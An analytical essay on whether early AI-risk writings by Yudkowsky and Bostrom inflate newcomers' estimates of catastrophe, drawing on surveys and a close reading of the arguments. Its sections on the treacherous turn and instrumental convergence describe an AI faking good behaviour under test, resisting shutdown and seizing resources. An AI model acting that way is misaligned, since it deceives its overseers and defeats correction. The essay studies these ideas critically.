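# Do introductory texts and courses predispose newcomers to high estimates of AI catastrophe?

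## What is the claim, and what would show it to be true?

The AI catastrophe that worries many AI researchers is human extinction caused by AI, or a disaster close to that in scale and permanence. Many people who work to prevent one first came across the idea in a small set of writings: Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, some fiction and, more recently, course reading lists. Critics argue that this material left newcomers more pessimistic than the evidence warrants, because it presented catastrophe as the default outcome of building advanced AI and newcomers read it before they encountered any objections.

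### Terms and institutions

The feared systems are more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people at most intellectual work, and a superintelligence would far exceed any human in almost every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes the standard worry that a very powerful AI with goals alien to ours might kill people, either deliberately to stop them interfering or incidentally, the way a road crew paves over an anthill. People could also cause a disaster by using an obedient AI to make weapons, but the early texts are mostly about losing control of AI.

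Yudkowsky wrote the essays known as the Sequences between 2006 and 2009, Bostrom's book followed in 2014, and courses and fellowships began to assign such material in about 2021. The Sequences gave rise to LessWrong, a web forum whose members call themselves rationalists. According to Ara's *Will AI lead us to extinction?*, their central belief was that uncontrolled superintelligent AI is the gravest threat to humanity. Effective altruism (EA) is an overlapping movement whose backers describe it as an "intellectual project" for doing the most good with limited resources. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes its growing focus on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. He and its president, Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

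In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a LessWrong post, the journalist Metz marvels that Yudkowsky built such a following on purpose. Yudkowsky's plan, which dates from the early 2000s, was to gather people who would see AGI as dangerous, and it worked.

### How far the estimates differ

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe. These estimates reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed that figure with estimates of 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei gave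 his figure in 2025 as the chance that things go "really, really badly".

Other estimates are much higher or lower. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 to warn about AI, says about 80%. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is sceptical of such forecasts, reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that Alexander's own estimates range from one in five to one in three. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at over 95% and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, at under 0.01%.

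Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society, as Axios points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), by the economist Tim Harford, quotes a panel of AI forecasters who put the chance of roughly a billion people dying at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

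The same people can give different estimates when the question is worded differently. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their final median estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, which were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. When the question covered a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. So comparing people who have read the introductory texts with people who haven't is of little use unless both groups answered the same question.

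Hinton calls all numerical estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe wild guesses, and his own have changed. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes him in 2024 putting the risk at more than 50%. Because the evidence constrains these estimates so loosely, framing and first impressions could easily move them in either direction.

### What "pessimistic prior" can mean

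Critics often say that newcomers acquire a pessimistic prior. The phrase covers at least three different things.

Strictly, a prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before weighing a particular body of evidence or argument. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had very different priors. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Someone can hold either view without knowing how a language model works. To find out whether newcomers have a pessimistic prior in this sense, a researcher has to ask them before they start reading.

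People also use the phrase for a rule about who has to prove what. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) traced part of the dispute between the same two groups to the burden of proof, meaning whether the worried must show that AI will be dangerous or the optimists must show that it will be safe. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a Georgetown University research centre, illustrates the effect with a six-sided die on which one face certainly has a star and three more might have one. An observer asked how confident they are that a star will come up could reasonably say one in six, since only one face is certain. If asked whether a star could come up, they would count four faces in six. The mathematics of evidence calls the first quantity Belief, which counts only what the evidence supports, and the second Plausibility, which counts everything the evidence fails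 to rule out.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from ignorance, and which end a person reports depends on where they place the burden of proof. A newcomer who learns to ask "has anyone shown that this is safe?" will drift towards 4/6, and one who learns to ask "has anyone shown that this is dangerous?" will drift towards 1/6, though neither has learned a new fact about AI. A researcher could detect this effect by asking the same person both questions.

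In the third usage, the number is a conclusion that someone reached after reading one side, even if they reached it early in their career. Suppose a reader starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and reads three independent arguments for catastrophe that each double the odds. The odds rise to 8 to 19, or about 30%. If there are three equally strong arguments against catastrophe, reading those too would bring the reader back to 5%. The test is to change what people read and see whether their number changes.

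The complaint about introductory texts is mostly that newcomers read only one side. Shifting the burden of proof is one way such reading might affect their estimates. In practice, the different senses of "prior" overlap. A newcomer who finishes a course with a 30% estimate of catastrophe will use that figure as a prior when interpreting the next piece of news about AI.

### Four statements that can fail separately

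The critics' claim is a chain, and it needs every link.

1. **Many entrants came through these texts.** Surveys that ask people how they first got involved can check this. Ian Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, gives the polemical version, in which Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction served as a recruiting pipeline and the subculture's alumni now staff the AI labs and safety institutes. Yet some of the most prominent worriers, Hinton among them, spent decades building neural networks before they raised the alarm. And Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, who are critics of the AI safety community, complain that it has "no single text" to argue with. That is awkward for the claim, although a community can outgrow a book that most of its members once read.

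2. **The texts framed catastrophe as the default.** One checks this by reading them. A default is what happens if nobody prevents it, so an author can call catastrophe the default and still think it unlikely, provided that he or she expects people to act. Whether newcomers keep those two ideas apart is a further question.

3. **Counterarguments came late or not at all.** Old syllabuses show what a course required, what it left optional and in which week each text came. Counting objections is not enough. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes the debate as layers: the objections that first come to mind, the usual rejoinders, the rejoinders to those, and so on. A reading list can be full of objections and still be one-sided, if it always stops at a layer where the author has the last word. It is also possible that nobody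 had written the next layer, in which case the fault lies with the sceptics as much as with the course.

4. **Readers' estimates ended higher than they otherwise would have.** This is the hard one, because "otherwise" can mean two things. Compared with reading nothing, any persuasive text raises estimates, and there is nothing wrong with that. The critics need the other comparison, with people who read the best of both sides.

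The fourth statement could be false even if the first three are true. Goedecke read all of the Sequences and spent years on LessWrong, and still finds the idea of extinction by AI "too silly to credit", though he admits to being conflicted. He is only one reader, but his case shows that someone can have long exposure to this material without being convinced by it.

### Two rival explanations

Suppose that people who have read this material do give higher estimates. One rival explanation is that worried people choose it: someone who thinks the danger absurd rarely signs up for a course about it, so a high average among readers may reflect who joined (a selection effect). The other is that the arguments are good, and that readers became more worried for the reason people ought to change their minds. The explanations can each be partly right. They do lead one to expect different observations:

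| Observation | If the material skews its readers | If worried people choose the material | If the arguments are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates before any reading | Ordinary | Already high | Ordinary |
| Change in people assigned at random to read it | Upward | Little | Upward |
| Effect of adding the strongest opposing case | Much of the rise disappears | Little | Most of the rise remains |
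| Careful outsiders who study both sides at length | Stay well below readers | Stay well below readers | Move towards readers' estimates |

A survey at Harvard in March 2026 shows how two of these can occur together. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience of a talk that Soares gave on the book, and 89 people answered both before and after. Their median estimate before the talk was already about 50%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023, though they weren't told to assume, as the Harvard audience was, that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. A gap that large suggests that people who were already worried chose to attend. But the talk and the discussion after it also seem to have raised estimates. The average rose by 6 percentage points overall and by 12 among those who had previously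 heard only a little about the subject, none of whom lowered their estimates. There was no comparison group, and people answered right after hearing Soares make his case, so some of the rise may be politeness.

At Harvard, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk arrived with estimates no higher than those of people who had heard a little. This counts somewhat against the critics, because we would expect a difference if exposure steadily increased pessimism. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone who knows little about AI risk and still comes to a talk with that title is probably not a typical beginner.

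Random assignment would deal with that problem, and Field (2025) tried it on a small scale in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. In a survey of 111 AI experts, he randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The passages made no significant difference to participants' beliefs. But they took under five minutes to read and the readers were already experts, so the result has little bearing on newcomers who spend weeks on a course.

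Field's survey is more useful on whether people become worried without the texts. Most of the people Field invited had published at a leading machine learning conference. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence, one of the central ideas of the early writing, is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers from the same community, which Alexander cites, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Together, the two surveys suggest that many researchers reach 10% without having absorbed the introductory texts, but they do not explain how anyone reaches 80%. Within Field's sample, the people least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned, which fits all three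 columns of the table.

Gowers came to the subject as an outsider who had long worried more about climate change. He now takes the risk of AI catastrophe more seriously, though he says he is far too uncertain to press a particular view on anyone. His change of mind could be evidence that the arguments are good. But much of what moved him was Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he read within 24 hours, so a critic could count him as one more reader of the same material.

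Better evidence would come from people who heard both sides at length. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, comes closest. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours over eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, and the sceptics' median estimate of the risk went from 0.10% to 0.12%. This is evidence against the idea that the arguments persuade anyone who studies them carefully, at least as things stood in 2023. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would move them, and there have been some since, so their estimates may be different today.

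The concerned group's results also gave the critics little support. Its median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants in the study did not attribute their change of mind to the arguments. If the estimates had been high because of a lack of counterarguments, eight weeks of counterarguments should have lowered them further, unless first impressions of this kind are hard to change. A study of people who have already made up their minds cannot separate those two possibilities. Doing so would require asking newcomers for an estimate before they read their first text.

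## What did the Sequences and Superintelligence teach about AI?

Readers can check the charge that the early texts framed catastrophe as the default against the texts themselves. The Sequences are hundreds of short essays, most of them about reasoning rather than AI, that Yudkowsky published on Overcoming Bias, a blog where the economist Robin Hanson also wrote. Yudkowsky made his case about AI more formally in a 2008 book chapter, and in 2014 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* worked similar ideas into one long argument.

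### Why an AI might not think like a person

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky says that asking what AIs would do is a trick question, because two AI designs could be less alike than a person and a petunia. On his imaginary map of possible minds, all humans fit into "a tiny little dot". Smarter minds that we would still recognise as people surround the dot, followed by whatever those minds might grow into, and then a vast range of minds unlike ours.

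In a draft of the book chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) explains why evolution makes humans resemble one another. If a trait needs ten genes to work and half the population carries each gene, only one organism in 1,024 would have all ten. Complex traits can therefore evolve only when nearly every member of a species already has the parts they depend on, so the whole species shares the same basic machinery. An AI has no such ancestry, so there is no similar reason to expect it to share human motives.

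He advises against generalising about all minds. A trillion bits can specify up to 2 to the power of a trillion minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has some property has that many chances to be true. A careful reader therefore shouldn't claim that every AI would be hostile, or that no AI could be.

The range of possible minds includes dangerous ones, but that doesn't tell us how likely a dangerous AI is, because engineers don't pick minds at random. To use one of Yudkowsky's own examples, almost no arrangement of a car's atoms makes a working car, yet Toyota builds Corollas reliably because its designers know what they are aiming at. The chance of a dangerous AI similarly depends on how reliably its builders can produce the kind of mind they intend.

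Yudkowsky also warns that people picture an AI as a person without noticing. He cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects insisted that God could attend to many events at once. But when they retold stories about God saving someone from drowning, they described him dealing with one thing at a time. Other subjects did the same, to a somewhat lesser degree, with stories about a fictional supercomputer named Uncomp.

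The warning applies to frightening pictures of AI as well as comforting ones. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a badly imagined AI is Agent Smith, the villain of *The Matrix*, who shows disgust at humanity as a person would. Yudkowsky also describes a "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", which is to assume that an AI would do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that is no reason to expect it to. His first serious example is the argument that we shouldn't build AI because it could wipe out humanity, which by his standard is incomplete until someone explains why the AI would do so.

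To fill the gap, he describes intelligence as an optimisation process, a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces". If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict where you will end up but not the turns along the way. Similarly, a weak chess player can predict that a master will win but not which moves the master will make. If powerful AI is like this, the main thing to know about it is its target, and much depends on what happens when that target is slightly wrong.

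### Why a small mistake might matter

Yudkowsky thinks a small mistake could leave the future with almost no value. In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), he argues that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth".

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine an AI that has nearly all human values but lacks one. Without boredom, it might replay a single excellent experience forever. If it valued pleasant feelings but not the things those feelings are about, it might feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. If it lacked only our concern for conscious experience, it might fill the universe with real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though he admits he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

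He considers the objection that boredom must be universal, since a mind that never tried anything new would lose out to minds that did. He replies that an AI would explore only while exploring helped it find something better, and would then spend most of its time repeating the best option it had found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because evolution turned a useful habit into an emotion. This is a reasonable account of a machine that maximises one fixed quantity, though later AI systems may or may not work that way.

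Yudkowsky writes in the essay that the future turns out dull "with very high probability" if the inheritance from human morals breaks, but he does not estimate how likely it is to break. Readers who accept everything in the essay can therefore still disagree widely about the risk. If "very high" means 95%, a reader who sees a 10% chance that the AI's builders will fail to pass on human values would put the chance of a worthless future from this cause at 9.5%, while a reader who sees a 90% chance of failure would put it at 85.5%.

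On the later reference page *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky narrows the claim to an AI that must act well "without further looking at humans". An AI that kept consulting people and accepted correction would fall outside this definition, and its makers might be able to repair a mistake in its goals. The 2009 essay doesn't state that condition. It also contains little of the supporting argument. Yudkowsky estimates that the conclusion relies on 75% of his blog posts and writes, "I'm going to assume that you've read the arguments". Regular readers of the blog had seen those arguments, but someone who followed a link straight to the essay would get mostly the conclusion.

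### The 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky made his case for an academic audience in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He chose a two-sided title because he thought AI might be humanity's best defence against other dangers, provided it was a "Friendly AI", his term for an AI whose makers had succeeded in giving it good goals.

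Yudkowsky writes that an AI's makers could fail by choosing a bad goal in good faith, as he thinks the first communists did, or by writing code that doesn't do what they expect. He illustrates the second with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it correctly sorted photographs it hadn't seen before, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warns in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal.

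He applies the lesson to Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal that machines should learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and to find human happiness rewarding. A weak machine of this kind could get smiles only by pleasing people. A superintelligence might get the same reward from tiny molecular smiley faces, and fill the galaxy with them. Its makers would see good behaviour throughout development and discover the fault when the machine had become too powerful to correct.

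Hibbard objected that the tank story doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning in general, where a system learns from rewards. In his design, people's expressions of agreement would keep training the machine's concept of happiness. Yudkowsky reports this in a footnote that cites Hibbard's paper and his own response, but readers of the chapter would have to look elsewhere to judge the dispute.

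The danger is greater if an AI improves too fast for anyone to step in. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to rewrite its own code would get better at rewriting it, and he compares this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. If *k* is 0.9994, a single fission leads to a chain of about 1,667 in total before the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.0006, as it was in Fermi's reactor, the reaction keeps growing. Fermi's reaction doubled every two minutes, or about 1,200 generations. That was slow enough to control only because a few neutrons emerge seconds late, and without the delay the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

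Fermi's team had added material to the reactor slowly and steadily, but its behaviour still changed abruptly. Yudkowsky suggests that AI progress could look slow until each improvement led to slightly more than one further improvement. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish how many further improvements each AI improvement would produce, or whether that number would stay above one as the easy improvements ran out. His other evidence is also by analogy, such as human brains growing gradually while their effect on the world rose sharply. He says that he can't calculate the answer, but he considers sharp jumps "possible, likely, and … the dominant probability".

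To show how a fast mind could gain physical power, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories. It uses money or deception to get someone to mix the products, then uses the result to build molecular machines, all within about a week. He says such an AI could rearrange the solar system to suit its goals, and could do harm without hating anyone, because "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else". Before telling the story, he warns that added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, though readers may well forget this warning and remember the story. He also admits that the pathway is just one he thought of.

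The chapter also mixes safety engineering with forecasting. Yudkowsky gives three reasons for assuming large jumps in intelligence: the assumption is conservative, it discourages people from building AI that they don't understand, and he thinks such jumps are probable. Only the last is a claim about what will happen. He points out that a bridge built for trucks will also hold a car, which is a good reason to build for trucks even if few will cross it. A newcomer who mistakes this design rule for a forecast will come away more pessimistic than the argument justifies.

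Yudkowsky also observes in the draft that there are no accident statistics for estimating the odds of an AI disaster, and concludes that this "makes AI catastrophes more worrisome, not less". This is sensible advice about how much care to take, but using it to estimate probability puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI will be safe.

He does describe easier futures. If the first powerful AI couldn't do catastrophic damage by itself, laws and a majority of Friendly AIs might be enough to protect people. He thought it should be possible to switch to that strategy if sharp jumps never came. He also describes a future in which nothing could save humanity, and judges it unlikely. But in the draft he wrote that Friendly AI was more likely to be "solvable but no one will get around to solving it in time" than to be impossible. This is about as close as he comes to an overall forecast,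 and he gives no probability.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson challenged the claim about speed on the blog where the Sequences were appearing. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated there whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson wrote about half of the posts in the original exchange, so the opposing view was well represented.

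Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It claims to have tools that can improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse shown in public. If any small group could get far ahead by improving its own tools, this one should have. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because good tools require "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.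 He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would be any different.

Yudkowsky thought that human brains were a better precedent for AI than Engelbart's laboratory. He emphasized "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its ability to produce more. He thought this helped to explain why humans, but not Engelbart's laboratory, had come to dominate the world.

Hanson listed factors that affect whether one competitor pulls far ahead of the rest. For example, a big lead is more likely if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less likely if information leaks and rivals can copy the leader. After Hanson changed some wording, Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added several of his own. They disagreed about how AI would score on those factors, and in 2008 no advanced AI existed to test their views.

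If Hanson was right, many AIs would improve at roughly the same pace and no single one could seize control. Yudkowsky himself thought ordinary laws might work under similar conditions. Hanson's example, the failure of Engelbart's team, makes a sudden takeover less likely, but it is no evidence that an AI would have good goals.

Late in the debate, Yudkowsky listed his positions in a post called *What I Think, If Not Why*. One was "The default case of FOOM is an unFriendly AI". In that case, he writes, researchers with only shallow insight would build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values might drift before becoming fixed. He says at the start that he is giving his positions "without justifying them" and leaving out many disclaimers. In one of the objections below the post, a commenter pointed out that software had been improving other software for decades without runaway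 growth, and expected machines to take over the rest of the work gradually.

People who followed the blog in 2008 saw Hanson's posts alongside Yudkowsky's. Someone who later read only the collected Sequences, which are Yudkowsky's essays, would have had to look for the debate separately.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, set out the argument in a more orderly way. He starts by arguing that there are several routes to superintelligence and that a machine might improve quickly once it could contribute to its own development. He sums up the speed of this process in a formula:

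rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once the AI does most of the work, optimisation power rises with the AI's own intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and progress is steady. If it rises faster than intelligence, progress slows. In these terms, Hanson's point about thousands of small insights is a claim that recalcitrance is high. The disagreement is therefore about how recalcitrance behaves, which the formula does not settle.

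Bostrom then argues that a superintelligence could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let it dominate the world. After that, humanity's future would depend on the superintelligence's goals.

Chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*, which courses later assigned, is about the goals a superintelligence might have. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could in principle care only about making paperclips. This contradicts the expectation that a sufficiently clever machine will work out what is right and then do it.

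How controversial the thesis is depends on how much it includes. Yudkowsky once put his version to the economist Bryan Caplan, and Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to judge. The rest included a denial of moral internalism, a view philosophers still debate, which holds roughly that anyone who sees that an act is right has some motive to do it. The point Caplan accepted is enough to show that a very intelligent AI might do harm.

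Chapter 7 also argues for instrumental convergence, the thesis that AIs with different final goals would tend to pursue the same means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A paperclip maximiser would resist being switched off because that would stop it making paperclips, and it would want our atoms as material for more. The thesis allows for exceptions, such as an AI that valued untouched wilderness and so had a reason to leave a lot of resources alone.

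Chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, "Is the default outcome doom?", combines these ideas. The first superintelligence might be able to shape the future as it liked. Its goals could easily have nothing to do with human welfare, and it would probably have reasons to gather resources without limit. People are made of useful atoms and need many other resources to live, so humanity could easily die out.

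Each step supports a little less than the conclusion needs:

| Step | What Bostrom argues | What the conclusion also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | An AI could speed up its own improvement | Further improvements don't become too hard too soon |
| Decisive advantage | A superintelligence could out-plan and out-invent people | Nobody stops it or catches up while it is still weak |
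| Orthogonality | A superintelligence could have almost any goal | Developers actually build one with a harmful goal |
| Instrumental convergence | Many goals give an AI reasons to seize resources | Nothing in its goals outweighs those reasons |

The biggest gap is in the orthogonality row. The thesis is about which minds are possible, but the conclusion depends on which minds people will build. Bostrom connects the two by suggesting that a simple goal is easier to program, and easier for an AI to learn, than the full range of human values, so a hurried developer would be likely to choose a simple one. He argues much less for this than for orthogonality, though the conclusion depends on it just as much.

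Bostrom doesn't put a probability on the conclusion, and small differences in how readers interpret his qualifiers can change the result a lot. If a reader gives each of the four steps, along with its assumptions, a 60% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is 0.6⁴, or 13%. At 80% per step it is 41%, and at 95% it is 81%. All three readers could say they found every step likely. The total risk from AI could be higher than any of these figures, because things could go wrong in other ways, such as a war between countries using AI weapons.

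### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn is that an AI could behave well in tests and still prove catastrophic once released. He presents it as a story, which *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints. In it, self-driving cars and military robots have accidents at first but become safer as they get smarter, and people who predicted disaster are repeatedly wrong. Researchers then build a much more general AI and test it in a sealed environment, where it behaves better and better. Bostrom writes that we "boldly go toward our doom" when they let it out.

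In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a weak AI with harmful goals might behave well because it sees cooperating as the best way to survive until it can act freely. An AI could also turn harmful without having long planned to deceive anyone. If its goal were to make its sponsor happy, it might be genuinely helpful for years, until it became clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

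The treacherous turn is a good argument against relying on behaviour alone, but readers can easily infer too much from it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI has harmful goals. If harmful AIs passed a test only 10% of the time and safe ones passed 99% of the time, a pass would lower that estimate to about 2.5%. If harmful AIs could fake good behaviour and passed 98% of the time, a pass would leave the estimate at almost 20%. The treacherous turn can therefore remove a reason for reassurance, but it gives no reason to go above 20%, and the 20% itself has to come from some other argument.

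The idea also makes the wider theory harder to refute, since a safe AI and a deceptive one could both behave well. Researchers would need other evidence, perhaps from inspecting an AI's internal workings, or from the clumsy attempts at deception one might expect from systems not yet clever enough to hide them.

Bostrom presents the optimists' case fairly in the story, listing five points in its favour, including the alarmists' failed predictions and the clear trend towards safer machines. But he also wrote the ending, in which all five turn out to be misleading, so readers meet the opposing case in a form he has already arranged to defeat.

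### How far the charge of framing holds

The charge fits Yudkowsky better than Bostrom. Yudkowsky explicitly wrote that unfriendly AI was the default result of a rapid takeoff, and he thought a rapid takeoff likely. He closed the 2008 chapter by saying that humanity's alternatives were probably "becoming smarter or becoming extinct", though he had just conceded that the argument for this "contains holes".

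Bostrom phrased both the title of chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* and the heading of its first section as questions. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map on the website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives his answer as "a plausible default outcome", which allows for other outcomes. Several later chapters discuss how people might prevent that outcome by controlling a superintelligence. In the preface, Bostrom calls this control problem quite possibly "the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced", and he allows that we might succeed.

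Bostrom's tone in *Superintelligence* is often darker than his claims. He tells the story of the treacherous turn in the present tense: the researchers release the AI, and doom follows. In the next sentence he says only that this is how it "could be the case" that greater intelligence becomes more dangerous. His telling makes it easy to misread the story as a prediction.

Some summaries have also made the argument sound firmer. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is about agents with a wide range of goals, while the Karlsruhe map applies it to "all superintelligent systems, no matter what their final goals". The map also equates existential catastrophe with extinction, whereas Bostrom's definition includes the permanent loss of part of humanity's potential, which people could survive. These changes are small and the map is careful, but a student who learned the argument from a looser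 summary could end up with a considerably stronger version than Bostrom published.

Bostrom tried to keep readers from being overconfident in his arguments. *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016) quotes his admission in the preface that many of the book's points "are probably wrong", and that he may have missed something important enough to overturn his conclusions. He asks readers to notice every "might" and "probably", because he placed each one deliberately. He still insists that ignoring superintelligence altogether would be worse. In a later interview, *Letter from Utopia*, he said that he wanted to draw attention to a risk that "should be taken seriously", which readers can do whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%. But readers can't learn from a general warning which of the book's steps is weakest, and those who read only chapter 7 won't see the warning at all.

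## How many people came in through these texts, and what part did fiction play?

If critics are right to blame the early texts for the pessimism, many people must have come to AI risk through them. The best figures come from the EA movement, which has supplied many of the people who work on AI risk. A large funder of that work surveyed 217 people in 2020, and researchers have surveyed the wider movement repeatedly since 2014.

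### The 2020 survey of invited respondents

The funder, Open Philanthropy, wanted to know what had drawn people into "longtermist priority work", meaning work to improve the distant future, including by preventing human extinction. Eli Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was open only to people whom staff or their advisers knew and expected to do a lot of good. The advisers suggested people who had come to their attention since 2017. Rose thinks most of the influences respondents described date from 2015 to 2018.

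Respondents wrote a short "origin story" and explained how they first learned about EA or neighbouring ideas, mostly rationality and Bostrom's work on existential risk. The median respondent was 20 when this happened, and more than a quarter were 18 or younger. The median year was 2015, the year after *Superintelligence* came out. When asked what age would have been best for them, respondents answered 16 on average.

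Rose then sorted the stories by source. Some involved both a friend and a text. For example, a friend might mention Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel in passing, and the person would love it and go on to spend a lot of time on LessWrong. Rose credited the novel in such cases, because only that book could have had that effect, while anyone could have recommended it. Personal contact was still the most common source. Another person played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%), including those where Rose credited a text.

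Very few respondents started with Bostrom. About 4% of the 217, or about nine people, first met the ideas in a school or university class, and Rose was surprised to find that even fewer first met them through Bostrom's work. Some others got his argument second-hand from the popular blog Wait But Why, whose post about superintelligence drew on Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

### Influence after the first contact

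Bostrom did much better when respondents said what had helped them most. Open Philanthropy listed 34 organisations, written works and meeting places, and asked how each had affected the respondent's "positive impact". An item earned 1 point if it had slightly helped, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and lost the same amounts for hindering. Respondents also picked their top three items. Earlier in the survey, before seeing the list, they had named the four factors from their whole lives that mattered most.

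The writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer ranked in the top group on several of these measures. So did 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom's influence, at least, must have come mostly after people had found the movement some other way.

Written works together received 20–30% of the credit among the listed influences, compared with 60–70% for organisations. Their share fell to about 15% on the one measure that also let respondents credit conversations with particular people. That measure used the open question about people's whole lives, which drew 867 answers. Only about 38% of those answers named a specific person or a listed influence, and many of the rest mentioned things like a supportive family. Written works made up about 15% of that 38%, or around 50 of the 867 answers.

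The 6% probably understates the texts' influence, because organisations can pass on what their founders wrote. Someone who credits MIRI with changing their career is indirectly crediting Yudkowsky, even if they never read the Sequences. People's memories of what influenced them are also unreliable. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% named one organisation or work as a top factor in their lives, then ranked a different one above it once they saw the list.

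A bigger difficulty is that respondents rated what had helped them do good. A reader could give *Superintelligence* the full 10 points for leading them to a career in AI safety and still think catastrophe is unlikely.

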